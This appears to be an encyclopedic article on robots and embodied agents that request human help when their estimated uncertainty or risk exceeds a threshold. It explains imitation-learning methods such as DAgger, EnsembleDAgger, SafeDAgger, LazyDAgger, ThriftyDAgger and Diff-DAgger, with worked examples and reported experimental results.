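# Uncertainty-triggered requests for human help in robot learning and embodied agents

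## What it means for a robot to ask for help

A robot makes an uncertainty-triggered help request when its own estimate of how unsure it is, or how likely it is to fail, rises above a threshold. It then stops and either hands control to a person or asks a question. Below the threshold, it carries on alone. Engineers have tried this on robot arms that insert pegs and route cables, on simulated cars, and on robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The aim is to have a person available when the robot is about to fail, without requiring that person to watch it all day.

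### Learning by imitation

Many of these robots learn by imitation. An expert performs a task repeatedly while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. The expert is usually a person steering the robot by remote control, though in simulation it is often a program. Engineers then use the recordings to train a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation.

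The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into, and a good expert rarely gets into trouble. If a robot arm drifts a centimetre off the usual path, its camera shows a scene slightly unlike anything in the recordings. Its next action is therefore likely to be a little worse, which takes the arm further off the path. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how badly a robot's mistakes can compound. If a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step, measured on the expert's own states, and no mistake affected later steps, a task of T steps would contain about Tε mistakes. But one mistake can leave the robot somewhere unfamiliar for the rest of the task, where it may get every later step wrong too. With T chances to make that first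 mistake and up to T wrong steps each time, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Some problems do reach this worst case.

Their experiments used video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a cloned driver kept falling off. Extra laps from the human expert did not help, because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

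The theoretical results are worse for robots that move in continuous space. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that execution error can exceed training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. The proof covers simple policies whose output varies smoothly with the current state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that sample from a richer distribution of actions, can avoid this exponential growth, and many current robots use both techniques.

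More training data also reduces the effect of compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated furniture-assembly task to study how long a robot should act before looking again. Compounding error had a large effect on the best duration with 100 demonstrations, but only a modest effect with 200 or more. So the T²ε argument explains why a robot may need help outside its training data, but it is a poor guide to how often a well-trained robot will need it.

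### DAgger, and why it is risky on a real machine

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train the policy on ordinary demonstrations. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action it should have taken. The engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and repeat. After several rounds, the training set contains the situations the policy tends to get into, including the difficult ones.

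Under suitable conditions, the expected extra cost then grows as uTε rather than T²ε. Here ε is the error rate on the policy's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over from there. u is small when the expert can always recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when a wrong action is irrecoverable, which brings the growth back to T²ε. In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the policy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

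DAgger puts a partly trained policy in control so that it will make mistakes. Those mistakes are harmless in a simulated kart race, where a kart that falls off the track is returned to the middle, but they can cause damage on a physical machine. A common variant reduces the risk by choosing at random, at every step, whether to execute the expert's action or the policy's, with the probability of using the expert's action shrinking from round to round. This choice ignores what the policy is about to do, so, as *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) points out, a highly unsafe action is as likely to be executed as a good one.

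DAgger also makes it hard for the human expert to provide good labels. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) note in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feedback to steer, and a driver gets none when the car ignores their commands. If the car obeys only some of the commands, the driver perceives something like a lag and may overcorrect. In their driving simulation, DAgger's learning became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. They suspect that this apparent lag had made the expert's labels worse.

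### Who decides when the person takes over

The obvious fix is to give the expert full control for an uninterrupted stretch, called an intervention. Either the person or the robot can decide when it begins. In human-gated control, the person watches the robot and takes over when they see trouble, as in Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger. In robot-gated control, the robot starts the intervention by requesting help.

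Human gating requires a person's full attention at all times. It also requires quick reactions, and Kelly and colleagues state that their method does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly spot and respond to danger. In their trial on a real car with simulated obstacles, one person taught the car and a second served as safety driver. Robot gating frees the person between requests, but each request interrupts whatever the person was doing, and if the robot fails without asking for help, there may be nobody watching.

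*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared human gating with robot gating in a study where ten participants each supervised three simulated robots threading a ring over a peg. With human gating, where the person decides when to intervene, participants had to monitor all three robots and had no other task. They intervened 10.6 times per session on average, and the robots completed 5.1 insertions. With SafeDAgger, a robot-gated method that requests help when it predicts a large gap between its own action and the expert's, participants could play a card-matching game between calls. But the robots called them 22.1 times per session and completed only 3.0 insertions. Whether letting the robot decide is an improvement therefore depends on how well it chooses when to ask.

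Interruptions can also lower the quality of the help. *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a robot model trained partly on operators' corrections, calls intervening "a disruptive event" and warns that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent corrections.

Robot gating is older than DAgger. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, work first published in 2009, Chernova and Veloso (2014) had a simulated car learn to weave through motorway traffic by choosing at each step whether to stay in lane, move left or move right. The car requested a demonstration when it had low confidence in its choice of action, or when its situation was further from any it had seen than three times the average distance between neighbouring training examples. The teacher could also correct a mistake afterwards, so the system was both robot-gated and human-gated. It assumed that the robot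 can pause while it waits, and the simulator stopped at each request. That assumption usually holds for a robot arm over a table, but not for a real car in the fast lane.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Chernova and Veloso's two tests correspond roughly to a distinction that recurs in later work, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A delivery robot that meets a cardboard box in a corridor may be unsure which way to turn because its teachers have passed boxes hundreds of times, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the situation, and another hundred demonstrations would show the same mixture. If the robot instead meets a sheet of ice that appears in no demonstration, its uncertainty about how to cross is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of training data, and a few demonstrations on ice would reduce it.

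A robot wastes its teacher's time if it treats a choice between equally good actions as a situation it hasn't learned to handle. Chernova and Veloso describe this problem in a car that learns from demonstrations and meets an obstacle it can pass on either side. Because the demonstrations differ over which side to take, the car's confidence there stays low and it keeps asking for help. The sensible course is to pick a side, and Chernova and Veloso later extended their method to represent such choices explicitly.

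Sometimes the choice does matter and only the person can settle it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested a robot arm that puts a cup into one of two bins, labelled "clean" and "dirty", on instructions as vague as "move the cup to a bin". A demonstration would show the arm how to reach a bin, which it can already do. It needs to know which bin the user wants, and it can find that out with far less human effort by asking. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single time step of human effort, because answering is easier than physically guiding the arm.

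The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, warn that many scores presented as epistemic also respond to noise and ambiguity. They add that unfamiliarity does not imply failure. A new tablecloth changes the whole camera image but may not make the cup any harder to grasp, and a robot can still fail at a delicate step it has seen many times.

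### Four outcomes and one threshold

Any trigger, whatever its score measures, can turn out in four ways.

| | The robot would have failed | The robot would have managed |
|---|---|---|
| **It makes a request** | needed request | needless request |
| **It makes no request** | missed hazard | correct silence |

Two ratios summarise the table. Recall is the share of dangerous situations in which the robot called for help, and precision is the share of its calls that were needed. The request rate is the share of all situations in which it called.

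In an invented example, a robot has to put ten glasses on a shelf and gives each a doubt score between 0 and 1. It asks for help with any glass that scores above a chosen threshold. Without help, it would drop the four glasses that score 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.35, and safely place the six that score 0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Needed requests | Needless requests | Missed hazards | Correct silences | Recall | Precision | Request rate |
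|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 57% | 70% |

Lowering the threshold prevents every drop but more than triples the requests for help. The robot would drop the glass with an uncertainty score of 0.35 while fairly confident, so to catch that one it must also ask about two safe glasses with higher scores. Only a score that ranks the dangerous glasses above the safe ones improves both recall and precision.

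Real hazards are usually much rarer than four in ten, which makes it harder to keep precision high. If a robot would drop 10 of every 1,000 glasses, and the trigger catches all 10 but also fires on 5% of the safe ones, the person gets about 60 calls and only one in six is needed.

The right threshold for asking depends on how bad a failure is compared with a request for help. If the person can always prevent the failure, the robot should ask when the probability of failure, multiplied by how many times worse a failure is than a request, exceeds one. For example, if breaking a glass is twenty times as bad as making a request, the robot should ask when the chance of dropping it exceeds 5%. Most uncertainty scores, however, are not probabilities. Disagreement among several trained copies of a policy, for instance, is a variance, and its value alone does not indicate a danger threshold. One response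 is conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that the answers it keeps include the true one with a chosen probability.

The motorway experiment shows all of these effects. When the robot car received demonstrations only on request, using a single hand-picked confidence threshold, it needed 1,008 demonstrations before it stopped asking. It was then in contact with other cars for 3.8% of the test drive. A better signal, using separate thresholds computed from the classifier's mistakes, cut these figures to 504 demonstrations and 1.9%. But the car still hit others after it stopped asking for help, because it missed hazards.

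Adding the teacher's corrections brought collisions in the test to zero. The full system used 703 demonstrations. The car requested 83% of them, though corrections made up 73% of the last hundred. With corrections alone, the car reached the same result after 547 demonstrations. Chernova and Veloso attribute the roughly 150 extra demonstrations to needless requests in states where the car would have acted correctly anyway. But the car that could ask for help collided 188 times during training, compared with 278 times for the car that could not. The only teacher was one of the paper's authors, so the figures are little evidence of how other teachers would fare.

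### Measuring the help

A missed hazard normally shows up as a failure. Needless requests are harder to count because, once a person takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done. Researchers can replay the situation in simulation, have someone judge whether the robot needed help, or compare whole training runs, as Chernova and Veloso did. Published precision figures therefore depend on which method the experimenters used.

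Success rates need to be read with similar care. Hoque and colleagues report them both for the robot alone and for the robot with a person on call. On the peg task, a policy trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 24 of 100 trials alone and in 17 of 20 with help. The second figure measures the robot and its supervisor together, so quoting it without the first would hide how much of the work the supervisor did.

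Researchers usually measure the burden on the person by counting context switches, or changes of control from robot to person. They also report how many steps the person spent in control, because ten short interventions can be more tiring than one long one of the same total length. Neither count includes the strain of watching the robot, so some studies use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task, including its mental demand and their frustration. These ratings can differ even when the counts are similar. In Hoque and colleagues' study, participants intervened about as often under human gating (10.6 times) as with LazyDAgger (10.0 times), a successor to SafeDAgger designed for fewer and longer interventions, but they reported more mental load and frustration under human gating.

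## Asking when copies of the policy disagree (EnsembleDAgger)

EnsembleDAgger replaces DAgger's random choice of who acts with a test of whether the robot's next action looks safe. Menda and colleagues train an ensemble of several copies of the policy, each a neural network with different random starting weights. Where training data are plentiful, the copies tend to agree because they have all learned the same answer from the data. In unfamiliar situations, the data don't constrain their answers, so they differ more. This ensemble disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

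### The decision rule

At every time step, the computer goes through the same routine:

1. Each network proposes an action, and the computer takes the mean and the variance of the proposals.
2. The expert chooses an action for the same situation.
3. The discrepancy rule requires the squared distance between the robot's mean action and the expert's action to be at most τ.
4. The doubt rule requires the variance to be at most χ.
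5. If both rules hold, the robot executes its mean action. If either fails, the expert's action goes to the motors.

Whoever acts, the expert's action becomes the training label, as in DAgger.

Suppose five networks steer a car, and in some situation they output −6, 0, 2, 6 and 8 degrees. The mean is 2 and the variance is 24. The expert would steer 3 degrees, so the squared discrepancy is 1. With τ = 4 and χ = 10, the action passes the discrepancy rule but fails the doubt rule, so the expert steers. The mean was close to the expert's action only because the scattered outputs happened to average out. If the networks had output 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the mean would have been the same but the variance only 0.4, and the robot would have steered.

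The discrepancy rule comes from SafeDAgger. Menda and colleagues object that a single fixed τ is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. A car can safely stray half a metre from the expert's line in an empty field, but not beside a wall. The tolerance should ideally shrink as danger approaches, but the robot has no model of where the danger is, so they use doubt as a substitute. They tried a tolerance that shrinks smoothly as doubt grows, then settled on two fixed limits because engineers can interpret those more easily.

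### Familiar does not always mean safe

Using doubt in this way assumes that experts keep a safe distance from danger. If they do, their demonstrations contain few dangerous states, so a state unlike any in the demonstrations is more likely to be near a failure, and the robot should hand over control there.

The assumption fails when the task requires passing through dangerous states. For example, a robot arm might have to slide a full cup along the edge of a shelf, one centimetre from the drop. Every demonstration passes through this spot, so the networks have plenty of data and agree closely, and the doubt rule does not trigger. If τ allows the robot to deviate from the expert by two centimetres, which is harmless in the middle of the shelf, the discrepancy rule does not trigger either, and the cup can fall. Menda and colleagues concede that their method conflates safety with familiarity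 and that such "bottleneck" states exist. Hoque and colleagues later added a separate estimate of risk to deal with them.

### Tests on a pendulum and a simulated runner

The first experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, an ensemble of ten networks, and a short control formula as the expert. The pendulum's state consists of only its angle and speed of rotation, so Menda and colleagues could map the states in which each rule lets the robot act. To compare the rules fairly, they searched before each run for values of χ and τ that would let the robot act in the same share of all states under both rules. They raised that share from round to round.

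Under the doubt rule, the permitted states clustered around those the expert had already labelled. The robot controlled the pendulum until it reached the edge of the familiar states, where the expert took over. Under the discrepancy rule, the permitted states were scattered across the map, and many were in dangerous regions where the networks' output matched the expert's formula by chance. The robot also rarely strayed far from the expert's usual path, so the new data added little to the original demonstrations. After three rounds, the robot trained under the doubt rule could stabilise the pendulum alone from a much larger set of starting states.

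Engineers can't map the permitted states of a complicated machine, so a further experiment fixed the thresholds in advance. A run counted as a failure if it left the region from which the expert could recover. Over 30 repetitions of six rounds each, the doubt rule with χ = 0.001 had no failures. The discrepancy rule had failures at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, with fewer failures but slower learning at 0.05.

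That record of no failures in 30 repetitions is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost one in ten. The comparison was also uneven, because the discrepancy rule let the robot act in a many times larger share of states, which gave it more chances to fail. The robot's faster learning under the doubt rule, despite being allowed to act in fewer states, is more persuasive evidence.

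The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motor commands. The expert was again a program, this time trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a score). Five networks learned over seven rounds of one run each, with up to 100 steps per run. Menda and colleagues tried five values of each threshold and repeated every setting 100 times. They recorded how well the robot ran alone and with the expert. The doubt rule Pareto-dominated the discrepancy rule, meaning that for the same loss in the joint score, it produced a robot that ran better alone.

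HalfCheetah has no strict notion of safety, so a high joint score only suggests that the runner stayed safe. HalfCheetah was also the only test of the two rules combined. The combination always improved the joint score, as a stricter test should. But the researchers report a gain in the robot's own performance over the doubt rule alone at only one of the five settings they tried, and that gain was slight. The experiments therefore support the doubt rule better than they support the full method. Later studies often use only the doubt rule and still call it EnsembleDAgger, as *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) does in its driving experiments.

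### The cost of asking the expert at every step

A practical reason to drop the discrepancy rule is that the computer needs the expert's action to compare it with the robot's. Menda and colleagues point out that the computer can check the doubt rule first and consult the expert only if that rule holds. But if the doubt rule fails, the expert has to act anyway, so the expert must supply an action at every step. A program can do this easily, but a person would have to steer continuously while the robot ignored some of the commands, which is what spoils labels in ordinary DAgger. The full method limits the risk of training but does not reduce the attention the expert has to give.

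SafeDAgger avoids this by predicting the discrepancy. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the driving network's internal features whether its steering would differ too much from the expert's. The safety policy requires recorded expert actions only for training. They set τ at 0.0025 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, which allows a difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. At that setting, about a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. In a sample of images, the safety policy seemed to react mainly to other cars and sharp bends.

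The tests used a racing simulator, and the expert was a program that knew the exact positions of all the cars. A driving network trained only on demonstrations drove the test tracks perfectly when the safety policy could hand over to the expert, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the network drove perfectly without the expert. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of new training examples, which were chosen at random rather than from the states the safety policy had flagged.

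A share of driving time does not show how often control changed hands. At 30 decisions per second, 7% could mean one long takeover per lap or a stream of very short ones. The difference does not matter when a program takes over, but it matters to people, and SafeDAgger interrupted them often in Hoque and colleagues' study. A human driver would need at least a second's warning. Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict the discrepancy one second ahead and saw a similar trend.

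### When the robot cannot pause

Handing over control can be dangerous in itself. When the robot and the expert want different actions, the command to the motors jumps at the moment of the switch. An arm above a table can usually tolerate that, but a walking robot may lose its balance. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, modifies EnsembleDAgger for such dynamic tasks in three ways:

- Training keeps every network's proposal within a set distance of the expert's action, without letting them all become identical, so that the doubt threshold keeps its meaning.
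- The computer blends the proposals of the networks and the expert into one compromise action instead of switching between them. Confident proposals get more weight, and the expert's gets more when the networks are far from it.
- Slowly varying random noise pushes the robot into new situations without making it shake.

Kobayashi compared the methods on three simulated robots, with 21 repetitions per condition. With a loose discrepancy threshold, EnsembleDAgger caused large drops in performance during data collection. A threshold ten times stricter kept performance high, but the trained policies were less robust to disturbances. CubeDAgger's policies were the most robust, and its performance during training rarely fell below the experts' own worst performance.

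In an experiment with a human expert, a four-legged robot had to scoop up three balls with a net while the expert watched through its camera and steered. Under EnsembleDAgger, the robot kept control early in each episode and made mistakes. The expert learned to get control back by exaggerating commands, since a large discrepancy between the expert's command and the robot's triggers the switch. The exaggerated commands then went straight to the motors, which drove the robot into walls and added bad examples to the training data.

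Kobayashi stopped testing EnsembleDAgger on this task after one trial because it burdened the operator too much. CubeDAgger completed three 30-minute trials, and the resulting policies scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. But the operator still has to steer throughout, so CubeDAgger makes shared control safer and more comfortable without reducing the attention required.

### Setting the threshold from human takeovers

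Menda and colleagues give no method for choosing τ or χ. In Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger, the human driver decides when to take over, and these takeovers are also used to set the doubt threshold. Each time the driver takes the wheel, the computer records the ensemble's doubt. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these records. For example, if the last three of twelve takeovers happened at doubts of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42, the threshold would be 0.36. The early takeovers don't count because the policy was much less trained then.

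To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started a simulated car from states with doubt above and below it. They drew both groups from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds so that the high-doubt group would not consist only of hopeless cases. Doubt clearly predicted danger in this task. The car collided 0.6 times and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 times when it started above.

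They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, and left automatic handovers to future work. The threshold is the average of the robot's doubt when a person took over, so some takeovers, perhaps about half, happened at lower doubt. If the threshold triggered requests, the robot would not have asked for help at those moments, even though the person saw a need to intervene. Collecting the takeover records also requires someone to watch the robot full-time at first.

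### When several actions are equally good

A deeper problem, which no threshold can fix, is that ensemble disagreement relies on the expert mostly having one preferred action in each situation, as Menda and colleagues assume. Where there are two, as in Chernova and Veloso's example of an obstacle that a car can pass on either side, the copies may split between them. If two networks steer 20 degrees left and three steer 20 degrees right, the variance is large and the robot makes a needless request. Simple networks can also fail in the opposite way. A network trained to minimise squared error on an even mixture of left and right turns may learn their average, which is straight ahead. All the copies then agree on driving into the obstacle, so the doubt rule does not trigger a request for help.

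*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) addresses this with a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. The policy generates a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. During training, it learns to remove noise that has been added to expert actions. While the robot is working, Diff-DAgger gives the policy the same task with the robot's planned actions. It adds fresh noise to them, has the policy try to separate the noise from the actions, and averages the error over 512 random draws.

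This error, the diffusion loss, is small when the plan resembles something an expert did in a similar situation, so a left turn and a right turn can both have a low loss. The robot asks for help when the loss exceeds a high percentile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th, for a set number of steps in a row, usually two, which filters out brief fluctuations. The method needs only one policy, and on a pushing task it made each round of retraining 7.8 times as fast as with an ensemble of five.

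Lee and colleagues tested whether requests for help matched failures by training policies to succeed about half the time and running 100 episodes per task without help. The pushing task, in which a robot moves a T-shaped block into place, had two versions. A single expert gave all the demonstrations for the first, while two experts took turns for the second, one favouring clockwise rotation and the other anticlockwise.

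| Task | Trigger | Failing episodes with a request | Successful episodes with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | Ensemble disagreement | 81% | 69% |
| Stacking cubes | Diffusion loss | 88% | 23% |
| Pushing, one expert | Ensemble disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing, one expert | Diffusion loss | 83% | 8% |
| Pushing, two experts | Ensemble disagreement | 29% | 10% |
| Pushing, two experts | Diffusion loss | 100% | 48% |

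The ensemble asked for help in nearly every episode when trained on one expert, but missed 71% of the failures when trained on two. Lee and colleagues suspect that the threshold caused the misses. It was set using the training data, where the two experts' conflicting plans already made the networks disagree, so the extra disagreement in a real failure no longer stood out. When several actions are good, the ensemble can therefore miss failures as well as ask for help needlessly.

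Diffusion loss caught every failure in the version with two experts, but it also interrupted almost half of the successful episodes. Each row shows only one threshold setting, and the ensemble might have done better with another. On a fourth task, plugging in a charger, the ensemble's published accuracy is impossible given its other figures, so those results contain an error.

Bad requests also led to a worse policy. After the same number of demonstrations with two experts, the image-based policy succeeded in 79% of trials when trained with Diff-DAgger and 59% when trained with the ensemble. Plain behaviour cloning, which makes no requests, reached 71%.

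Later comparisons by other groups, each promoting a competing method, are more mixed. In *DISEIL*, Khanal, A V and Rana (2026) gave each trigger 20 new demonstrations on several simulated tasks. The choice of trigger mattered a good deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On the pushing task with images, Diff-DAgger reached 89.0%, the ensemble 83.2% and SafeDAgger 78.1%. On the door-opening task, the three were within two points of each other. In a simple grid world, the only task with a human expert, SafeDAgger and the ensemble tied at 88.8% with images.

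The diffusion loss also does less well on large models. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In simulation, the loss caught 61.3% of failures and raised false alarms in 10.2% of successful runs. When a real robot stacked blocks, the scores for successful and failed runs overlapped for most of the task.

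Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) found on four real-robot tasks that Diff-DAgger often requested help during runs that were going well, particularly in the early rounds. On one task, moving a slice of bread from a toaster to a bowl, the robot's success rate was 35% before training with Diff-DAgger and 30% after two rounds, though with 20 trials per figure that difference could easily be chance. Their paper, *Reward-DAgger*, uses a separate model to estimate the robot's progress and requests help when progress drops or stalls. This trigger rarely interrupted successful work, but it cannot request help until something has already started to go wrong.

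## Asking within a budget, on novelty and on risk (ThriftyDAgger)

ThriftyDAgger requests help in unfamiliar states and in familiar ones where the robot is likely to fail. Hoque and colleagues designed it to catch the dangerous but familiar steps that ensemble disagreement misses, such as threading a ring over a peg.

ThriftyDAgger also lets the engineer choose how often the robot should ask for help. It then computes the thresholds from that rate, so the engineer doesn't have to pick them by hand.

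### Estimating novelty and risk

The novelty score measures disagreement among five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the expert's data. It is the variance of their proposed actions, averaged over the action's components, such as sideways movement or the opening of the gripper. An action in the peg task has five components, so a disagreement about the gripper alone adds only a fifth of its variance to the score.

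The risk score needs an estimate of how likely the robot is to finish the task. Hoque and colleagues define a function Q for this:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of G(s₀) + γG(s₁) + γ²G(s₂) + …

The robot starts in state s = s₀, takes action a, and then follows its own policy through states s₁, s₂ and so on. G is 1 if a state counts as finishing the task and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so at most one term is nonzero. A run that succeeds after k steps contributes γᵏ, and a run that never succeeds contributes 0. With γ = 0.9999, Q is still 0.99 when success is certain but 100 steps away, so Q is close to the probability of success, and the risk is 1 − Q.

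A separate neural network learns Q from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Training minimises this loss:

loss = ½ (Q(s, a) − target)²

The target is 1 if s is a goal state. Otherwise it is γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the robot's policy would take in the next state, s′. Suppose the network estimates the chance of success at 0.90 as the ring approaches the peg, but at 0.60 one step later, when the ring has tilted. The target for the earlier state is then just under 0.60 and the loss is about 0.045, so training lowers the 0.90 estimate. Over many transitions, the estimates spread backwards from the goal to earlier states.

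This loss never sets a target of zero, even for the last step of a failed run. Estimates for states from which the robot cannot succeed can only fall gradually, through the small discount and what the network learns from similar states, so they may stay too high for some time. The researchers respond that Q only has to separate risky states from the rest, which requires less accuracy than choosing actions would.

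A bigger practical difficulty is obtaining the failures needed for training. The network needs examples of the robot's own behaviour, so in the peg task the robot ran ten test episodes by itself after every 2,000 training steps. This is fine in simulation, but Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, object that failures can be catastrophic in a deployed system and that collecting them defeats the purpose of a safety monitor.

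The robot requests help when either score exceeds its threshold. In practice, the risk score matters only in familiar states, because a novel state triggers a request anyway and the Q estimate is unreliable far from its training data.

### Turning a budget into thresholds

The budget, α, is the share of time steps at which the robot should request help. ThriftyDAgger sets the novelty threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the novelty scores for all the states the robot has visited, so that a share α of the scores exceeds it. It sets the risk threshold the same way from the risk scores, and recalculates both after every episode. With α = 1% and 5,000 recorded states, each threshold lies just below the 50 highest scores.

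Because each trigger has its own quantile, the two together can fire at up to twice the budget. In the peg task, with α = 1%, novelty caused a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%.

The thresholds come from past states, so the budget is not a hard cap. If someone moved the robot to a harder workplace, far more than 1% of the new states might exceed the thresholds, and the robot would ask more often, as it should. But those difficult states would then enter the record and raise the thresholds, so the robot would gradually return towards its usual rate of asking, whether or not it had learned to handle them.

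Hoque and colleagues suggest changing α with circumstances, for example lowering it at night when fewer operators are available. They set α to 1% in their experiments and left the effect of other budgets to later work. A budget can also limit the amount of help instead of the frequency of requests. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* compares ThriftyDAgger with other methods under the same limit of 2,000 steps of expert involvement.

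### Keeping the person in control for longer

Each request interrupts the person, so it makes sense to get more out of each one. SafeDAgger gets less, because it uses the same predicted gap to start and end an intervention. When the prediction hovers around the threshold, control switches back and forth between the robot and the person.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changed the rule for handing control back to the robot. While the person steers, the computer can measure the gap between the person's actions and the robot's proposed ones instead of predicting it. The robot regains control only when this gap falls below a stricter threshold than the one that started the intervention. Using two thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth around a single value, much as a thermostat avoids rapid switching by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.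 During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions, so that the person demonstrates corrections from a wider range of states.

On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger cut the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. Both rules were then tested, with no further policy learning, on a real arm that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle within 15 actions. The arm succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with SafeDAgger's rule and in 8 of 10 with LazyDAgger's, while interventions fell from 2.65 to 1.05 per trial. LazyDAgger's two thresholds were set equal in this test, so the improvement came from comparing real actions, not from a stricter threshold.

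Five of the SafeDAgger trials ran out of actions because the arm took control back from the person too early. But SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger start interventions in the same way, and they missed hazards at a similar rate. The arm failed to ask for help despite a large gap in three SafeDAgger trials and two LazyDAgger trials, and those two were LazyDAgger's only failures.

LazyDAgger's thresholds also take trial and error to set. Each new pair of values requires another training run and more work from the supervisor.

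ThriftyDAgger keeps the stricter hand-back rule and adds a risk condition. The person keeps control until both the squared difference between the robot's proposed action and the person's is below its average over the states the person has visited, and the risk is below the median for the states the robot has visited. The median is a demanding standard when interventions start at the 99th percentile. Risk also tends to fall as a task nears completion, because fewer steps remain in which to fail, so the person may have to steer until the hard part is over.

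Interventions are much longer with ThriftyDAgger. In successful training episodes of the peg task, they averaged about 50 actions, compared with 9 for LazyDAgger and 5 for SafeDAgger. Without the risk score, ThriftyDAgger averaged 8, which suggests that the risk condition accounts for most of the extra length.

### Peg insertion and cable routing

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A person controlled it through a keyboard, and the simulator paused between key presses. Every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps, in episodes of at most 175 steps. The researchers tested each trained policy alone and with a person available to help.

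| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Interventions per successful trial with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24/100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 4.00 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 1.73 |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 57/100 | 20/20 | 1.15 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 0.33 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 1.39 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 1.35 |

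ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy and was the only robot-gated method with no failures when help was available. It succeeded in all 20 of those trials, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

By contrast, having a person on call raised LazyDAgger's success rate only from 48% to 55%. The robot asked for help more than once per successful trial, but at the wrong moments.

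Removing either trigger lowered the policy's success rate without human help by 24 percentage points. When help was available, the version with only the risk trigger rarely asked for it and failed in 8 of 20 trials, while the version with only the novelty trigger failed in 2. Each version had trained its own policy, so these failures reflect the policies as well as the triggers. Both triggers also improved unaided success in a block-stacking experiment, where ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 52 of 100 trials, compared with 31 when the risk trigger was removed and 8 when the novelty trigger was removed. HG-DAgger did slightly better than the full method, with 56.

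ThriftyDAgger's peg policy beat HG-DAgger's by 73 to 57, but this does not establish that ThriftyDAgger chooses better moments for human intervention than a person does, because it also collected far more data. Excluding the initial demonstrations, the person supplied 4,153 actions during ThriftyDAgger's training and 1,705 during HG-DAgger's. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the version without novelty received 2,555 actions, more than HG-DAgger, and reached only 49. The published totals correspond to a single training run per method, so another run could have produced a different gap.

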